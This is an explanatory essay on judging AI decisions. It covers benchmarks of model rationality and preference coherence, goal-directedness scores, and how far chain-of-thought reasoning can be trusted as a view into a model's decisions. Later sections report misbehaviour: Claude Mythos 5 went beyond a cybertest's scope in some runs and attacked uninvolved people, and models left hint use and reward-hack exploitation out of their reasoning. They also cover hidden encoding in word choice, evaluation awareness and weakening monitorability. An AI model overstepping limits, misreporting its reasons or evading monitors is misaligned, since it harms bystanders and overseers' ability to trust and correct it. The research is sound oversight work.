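In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know what economic theory recommends. They listed 64 "elements of rationality", from arithmetic to game theory, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write 24,500 multiple-choice questions about 49 of them. One element is avoiding the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing a project just because one has already spent money on it. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of those valid.

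Fourteen models answered questions graded from 1 to 13 for difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written the questions, came first. It did very well up to grade 5 but no better than guessing from grade 9, where questions required the best response to another player's strategy. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could not reliably beat guessing. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

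Raman and colleagues needed every question to have one right answer. Where theory doesn't single out one choice, they name the standard in the question, for example by asking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A correct answer then shows that a model can work out what the theory recommends, but not that it would follow the theory when managing somebody's savings. Similarly, a student can define the sunk cost fallacy in an exam and still sit through a bad film because they paid a lot for the ticket.

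They also let users decide how to grade the answers. A user who wants an ideal financial adviser can penalise every human bias, while a psychologist who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can reward the same biases. A model that commits the sunk cost fallacy would fail the first user's test and pass the second's with the same answers.

### Do stated preferences fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 states ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then looked for a utility function that would predict each model's answers, allowing for some randomness. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three preferences formed a cycle.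 The utility functions also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. The choices are facts about GPT-4o, but the exchange rate comes from a curve the researchers fitted to many separate choices.

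A common criticism of such studies is that models' answers shift with wording and format. Mazeika and colleagues tried to rule this out by changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, and by placing questions after long extracts of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed little. But models sometimes chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They inferred that always answering "A" was how GPT-4o expressed indifference when it had to pick a letter, so they counted it as a 50–50 preference, which also made the utility functions more accurate.

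This is a plausible reading of the car example, but others have chosen differently. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models, counts cycles as incoherent even if a bias towards one position causes them. It too found fewer cycles in more capable models. But after it excluded models with a strong position bias, the trend weakened on its Quora questions and was too small to distinguish from chance on its GDPval tasks.

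*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) keeps the wording and order fixed and applies a stricter rule. If a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it must choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. A model that chose X over Z only 60% of the time would have no cycle but still break the rule. Every model in the study broke this rule on every dataset, to a degree that no single ranking could explain if the randomness were the same for every option.

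That last condition is important. Suppose you always take $20 over $10 but have little idea what a certain painting is worth to you. You might choose $10 over the painting 52% of the time and $20 over the painting 53% of the time. The rule requires you to choose $20 over the painting 100% of the time, yet your preferences seem sensible. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own amount of randomness, so their finding of a single ranking could hold even if preferences violated the rule in this way.

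### Making an option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that researchers can fit a utility function to almost any fixed list of choices. They tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers curing a disease to receiving a kayak, it should still prefer the cure when the cure becomes more effective. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one.

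On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The models could evidently rank the two versions, but they did not apply that ranking consistently when comparing each version with something else.

Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether each curve had a statistically clear trend. The two measures rank the models very differently.

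| Model | Curves that never fell | Curves with a clear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5, before training as an assistant | 10.1% | 87.4% |

One reason is that a flat curve never falls, so a model whose choices didn't change with any improvement would score 100% on the first measure. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. Some flatness is reasonable, since curing a terrible disease should be preferred to a kayak however effective the cure is. But the first measure can't distinguish firm values from indifference to the details. It also counts a drop from 50% to 48% as a failure, the same as a complete reversal. Opus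 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the different versions, although people then picked out 35 sets for revision and GPT-5.5 vetted them all.

Larger models were not always more coherent in these results. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's assistant version from 79.5% to 70.7%. Models also did better on questions about life and species than on those about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training text.

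A model's stated preferences may have limited influence on what it does, even when they are well ordered. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' answers. These utilities predicted 94% of further answers of the same kind, but the study reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found a partial connection. In response to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

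### How hard does a model try?

A model that does badly at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

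In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error, so a careful builder would average several. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model using its full ability would reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the models' full ability by giving them the measuring task on its own, recording their errors, and simulating the towers they would have built with estimates that accurate. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

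Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one that measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. The score also differs from task success. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower than they did for a similar result.

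The drop in measurements is a fact about the models, but describing it as a lack of goal-directedness depends on the goal the testers assigned. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to be brief or finish quickly. If a model's goals include speed as well as height, it might be right to stop after one measurement. It would then score badly for the same reason that the woman in the café seems irrational to someone who thinks she hates coffee. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it was able to build.

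The estimate of ability is also partly a judgement, because it assumes that a model tries harder at the short tasks than at the long one, and that the model knows how to combine them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and also searches its internal activity for information about its goal. The agent's behaviour changed with the task's difficulty and with irrelevant cues that looked like goals, but not when the researchers altered the task without making it harder. Such checks can show that a failure comes from weak ability or distraction, which the final result alone would not reveal.

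### Questions on which experts disagree

All these tests had some standard by which an answer could be wrong. Newcomb's problem is different because experts disagree about whether to take one box or two. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore separated questions about decision theory that have agreed answers from questions of attitude. For example, whether you should take both boxes is a question of attitude, but even people who would take one box accept that causal decision theory recommends taking both.

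A later benchmark, DTBench, makes the same separation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes DTBench results, Oesterheld wrote most of the 537 questions for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Only the 407 questions with agreed answers count towards a model's score, and guessing would earn 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes. Epoch AI describes the 407 answers as "objectively correct", and a second expert checked each of them. A realist about rationality could add that the other 130 questions also have correct answers, which nobody has yet been able to establish.

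Researchers can still count the answers to attitude questions, as long as they treat the total as a survey result. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, gave 15 models 64 Newcomb-like problems and found that on average 84% of their answers supported evidential decision theory. That figure describes the models' opinions, and only someone who has already decided that evidential decision theory is right can treat it as a score. Grading the answers against what most experts think would measure agreement with experts, so a model's score could change because the experts had changed their minds.

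Testers could also check whether a model's attitudes are consistent, without deciding which are right. The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports early signs that models are less willing to cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, though the two problems have a similar structure. If the twin's choice matches yours as reliably as the predictor's forecast does, an evidential decision theorist will take one box and cooperate, while a causal decision theorist will take both boxes and defect. Taking one box but defecting requires some further reason for treating the cases differently.

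The most capable models' choices may not show which answer is right. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with agreed answers, and on tests of general ability, were more likely to take one box. This could be because one-boxing is the better choice, but capable models may also have learned more from the same written debates, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

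Training can also change a model's attitude without giving it a better argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how this happened to Kimi K2.6. In the training method it discusses, copies of a model play one another, and the training reinforces the reasoning of copies that earn more than the group's average. If three-quarters of the copies cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn $750,000 on average, defectors $751,000 and the group $750,250. The training therefore reinforces defecting, along with the causal reasoning that supports it, even though copies that all defect earn only $1,000 each. Surveys of Kimi's opinions before and after such training would give different results, and neither would show which theory is correct.

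### How many tries have to succeed?

Testers also have to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, even when everyone agrees on the right answers. They can give credit for every correct try, or only for questions that a model gets right every time.

The drop in a model's score under the stricter rule depends on how its errors are spread, which is a fact about the model, and on how many tries the testers choose to require. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will get five in a row right 86% of the time and twenty in a row right only 54% of the time. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions and no others will score 97% however many tries are required.

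*JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents build web applications, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Qwen3.8 Max scored 89.6% on individual tasks, but only 57.6% of its applications were successful as a whole. It succeeded in all three attempts on 38.6% of the problems. If every attempt had an independent 57.6% chance of success, Qwen would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 19% of the problems, so it seems to have been reliable on some and unreliable on others. The rule also affects the ranking, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on individual tasks but came third on whole applications.

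*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is tested by repeating a question, from perturbation stability, which is tested by rewording it. GPT-3.5's coherence, for example, hardly changed when Chen and colleagues made its answers more random, but fell sharply when they reworded the prices. To measure perturbation stability, testers have to decide which changes are irrelevant. That is easy when "1 point = 2 units" becomes "half a point = 1 unit", because the two are arithmetically equivalent. It is harder when "What would you do?" becomes "What should you do?", since a sensible person might answer those questions differently.

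## How can an AI's decision be judged when its reasons are hidden?

Researchers who test a model usually know everything relevant about the problem, because they wrote it. People who supervise an AI at work may know less than it does. Suppose an AI can take a certain gain of 80, or a gamble that pays 100 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise loses 200. It gambles. The observer works out what the gamble was worth on average:

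0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

She calls the choice irrational. But the AI may have had evidence, which she hasn't seen, that raised the probability of winning to 0.99. The gamble was then worth much more than 80:

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97

### Four ways to judge the gamble

The verdict depends on the standard she uses, and in some cases on whether the AI really had the evidence.

| Judged by | If the AI had the evidence | If it did not |
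|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Good if it wins, bad if it loses | Good if it wins, bad if it loses |
| The AI's information | Rational, since 97 is more than 80 | Irrational, since 70 is less than 80 |
| The observer's information | Irrational | Irrational |
| Whether the AI can convince the observer | Rational if it can show her the evidence | Not rational, unless it misleads her |

Even without the evidence, the AI would win nine times out of ten, so an observer who judges by outcomes would usually praise a bad choice. In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) reject this way of judging. They say that someone hit by a door falling from an aircraft while crossing a street still acted rationally, because crossing would normally have succeeded and nobody could have foreseen the door.

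The observer can learn something from the outcome about what the AI knew. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI had the evidence, and that it would have gambled either way. If it wins, that chance rises only to about 52%, which should hardly reassure her. If it loses, the chance falls to 9%, which should worry her.

Judging the decision by the evidence the AI had seems fairer, but substantive rationality also requires the AI to have responded to that evidence. The AI might have had evidence that supported the gamble, but gambled only because its training made it favor large prizes.

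The AI should have taken the 80 based on the observer's own information, and she would be right to take it if she were choosing alone. But she also knows that the AI chose to gamble, which may be a sign that it has information she lacks, like the adviser who has heard where the miners are.

The AI could settle the matter by showing her the evidence. If it can't, its choice may still be rational in Gilboa's "subjective" sense, as long as she can't convince the AI that the choice was wrong.

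### Does a rational choice have to be verifiable?

Some people may want to call a decision rational only if others can check the reasons for it. Otherwise, an AI could defend any choice by claiming to have evidence that nobody else can see. Dogramaci also argues that people call one another rational partly to show whose conclusions they can rely on. If so, rationality that nobody can detect would be useless for that purpose.

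But suppose the AI had the evidence and used it correctly, and an engineer deleted the records the next day. If rationality required verification, the choice would stop being rational, although nothing about the AI or the gamble had changed. Whether the choice was rational would also depend on who checked it, as with Gilboa's test of convincing others.

A defender could require only that someone with full access and enough skill *could have* checked the choice when the AI made it. This deals with both problems, but it no longer helps the observer, because a choice can meet this condition even if nobody she knows can check it.

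The objections seem stronger. An AI's claim to have secret evidence gives the observer little reason to believe the claim, but it could still be true. When she checks the records, she is trying to find out whether the AI had good reasons, and her checking doesn't change whether it did.

She can still insist on verification before she trusts the AI. Suppose she can veto the gamble and take the 80. A veto loses her 17 on average if the AI had the evidence, and gains her 10 if it didn't. If *q* is the probability that it had the evidence, she should allow the gamble only when 17*q* is more than 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above about 37%. Below that, she should veto it, even though the AI's choice may well be rational. She isn't calling the AI irrational by doing so, just as a bank that requires two signatures on large payments isn't accusing its staff of fraud.

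The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A system could reason well but be hard to monitor, or reason badly in a way that is easy to see. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI expects the quality of oversight to determine how far people can trust AI systems as those systems take on longer tasks.

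### Whose measure of success?

So far, the observer has assumed that the AI should maximize its average gain. By the textbook definition, a rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score highest on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The measure comes from outside the agent, usually from its designer.

Judging a machine by its behaviour lets people evaluate it without taking a position on whether it has a mind. Russell and Subramanian say that what an agent does matters first, not whether it thinks. Similarly, *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) says that an external measure allows an observer to assess a system without knowing its internal mechanisms. This works for comparing two systems' results over many tasks, but it is less helpful for a single choice, because the same work defines acting rationally as choosing the best action *given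 the information available*. An observer can measure how much the AI won without knowing whether it had reason to expect a win.

A badly chosen measure can also make absurd behaviour rational. Russell and Norvig describe a cleaning agent whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent will bring in dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. The designer wanted a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. The agent is rational by the textbook definition, and the designer chose the wrong measure.

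People who agree about the facts may still want to judge a decision by different measures. Suppose everyone accepts that the probability of winning the gamble was 0.99. The designer cares about the average gain. The user would go bankrupt if the gamble failed, which they consider as bad as losing 2,500. A lender would absorb the loss of 200 if it failed, but gets no share of any gain.

| Whose measure | Certain gain | Gamble |
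|---|---|---|
| Designer | 80 | 97 |
| User | 80 | 74 |
| Lender | 0 | −2 |

The gamble is the better choice by the designer's measure and the worse one by the other two. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, and the textbook definition doesn't determine whose measure to use.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that the textbook approach assumes programmers can specify an objective completely. In practice, they may leave it unclear whether something like fuel efficiency is part of the objective. The article says an agent with an incomplete objective should pursue it in a way consistent with human values. That would rule out robbing the lender, but it doesn't show how much weight the AI should give to a 1% risk that the lender will lose 200. Somebody has to decide that, preferably before the AI chooses, because people who pick the measure afterwards can make almost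 any choice look rational or irrational.

### Records and repeated trials

Once the observer has a measure, she can look for evidence of what the AI knew, most directly in a record of its inputs. If a market report in the record supports a probability of 0.99, she can redo the calculation. If there is no such report, the AI might still have relied on something it learned in training, which the record would not contain. Even if the report is there, the AI may not have used it.

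To find out whether the report made a difference, she can run the same AI many times with the report and many times without it. If it gambles in 95 of 100 runs with the report but only 5 of 100 without it, the report clearly matters. If it gambles in 95 of 100 runs either way, it probably didn't gamble because of the report.

A single run can be misleading because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary too, so one run can't establish whether they are accurate. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of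 the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched only one run would probably have missed this behaviour.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious case, in which the model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigators recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which would have made the attack harmless, much as the hidden evidence would make the gamble sensible. But its arguments for this conclusion were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief therefore can't fully explain what it did. The investigators found similar results with models from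 other developers.

Reruns have a weakness too, because they are tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested is harder to judge from the results. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Do models write down their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text might explain why the AI gambled. Researchers often test its reliability by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

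*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports these figures, adds that reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

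Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search also found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A customer who sees only the final answer will therefore miss many acknowledgements that a monitor could find in the reasoning.

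A model may leave out good influences more often than bad ones when it explains a decision. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If the AI that gambled behaves the same way, it may be especially likely to leave out a sound tip that made its choice rational.

How often a model's reasoning reveals an influence also depends on where the influence came from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions where the user had a preference, such as a conservative view on a county's vote about resettling refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in information from a tool, such as a batch of emails. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to record a decision to do so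 if the preference had come from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across the 15 models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. An AI that manages money would probably get most of its evidence from tools, so this result is more relevant to the gamble than tests with a professor's remark.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make the reasoning false, because any short explanation has to omit something. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of their tests, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it was incomplete. They also sampled many explanations for the same answer. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would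 mention a professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

An incomplete explanation can still be accurate. Suppose the AI writes that the gamble usually pays and that 100 is more than 80. Both statements are true, and both may have influenced its choice. But the observer also needs to know about the evidence for 0.99, because without that evidence taking the gamble would have been a mistake. It hardly helps the observer that one of 16 other explanations would have included it.

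### Using explanations to predict choices

An AI's explanation may be better judged by whether it helps people predict what the AI will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different case. Reading the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons.

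However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The observer could test the AI in the same way. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor the model named as decisive and check whether its choice changes as its reasoning implies. If the AI says it gambled because the probability was 0.99, she can lower the probability to 0.9 and see whether it takes the 80. At 0.95 it should still gamble, because the gamble is better than the certain gain whenever the probability is above about 0.933. If the AI passes at many values, it probably chooses the way it says it does, at least in cases like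 these.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that no single test is enough, because written reasoning can mislead in three ways:

- The model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification. Hint tests can detect this.
- It may need to write *something* in order to think, although the words don't reflect its thinking. Researchers can look for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance changes as expected.
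- It may hide information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the reasoning should then make the model do worse.

They found that no leading developer publishes results for all three. The developers' own reports are mixed. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, but less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, since outsiders can't reproduce these results without it.

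### Measuring what happens inside

If the AI's written reasoning leaves out the evidence, its internal activity might still reveal it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether particular internal states affect what its models do. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scale Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. A score of 1 means the state is absent, and scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the measurements connect the state to a specific choice.

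The observer needs this distinction between an AI that had the evidence and one that acted on it. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the state it measured changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Likewise, a high score for "estimates the probability at 0.99" would not show that the AI would have taken the 80 without that estimate. To find out, researchers would have to change the estimate inside the model and see what the model chose. As with Alice's poker hand, they would also have to show that what they changed was an estimate.

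### What a report on the decision should state

Each kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another. The inputs show what information was available to the AI, the reruns show what made a difference to its decision, and the written reasoning suggests what to vary in the reruns. Other people can check the resulting verdict only if the report on it states five things.

| What to state | In the case of the gamble | What could reverse the verdict |
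|---|---|---|
| Goal | The highest average gain | Treating the loss as worse than −1,900 |
| Information | A market report that supports a probability of 0.99 | Finding that the report supports only 0.9 |
| Options | A certain 80, or the gamble | A third option worth more than 97 |
| Standard | The highest expected utility on the AI's information | Using the observer's information instead |
| Judge | An auditor who read the records and reran the AI | A judge who reads the same records differently |

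The verdict on an AI's reasoning depends partly on the judge, which is easy to overlook, especially when the judge is another AI system. Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the share of reasoning classified as faithful varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the method. When Gema and colleagues had a second model repeat the first one's grading, their main findings held, but for every model graded, the second grader classified more of the reasoning as recording the decision to follow the user's preference.

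If the records are missing and nobody can rerun the AI, the auditor should report that the AI's information is unknown, instead of assuming it had the same information she has and calling the choice irrational. She can still say that, for an agent seeking the highest average gain, the gamble was a mistake if the AI's evidence supported a probability below about 0.933 and the right choice if it supported a higher one.
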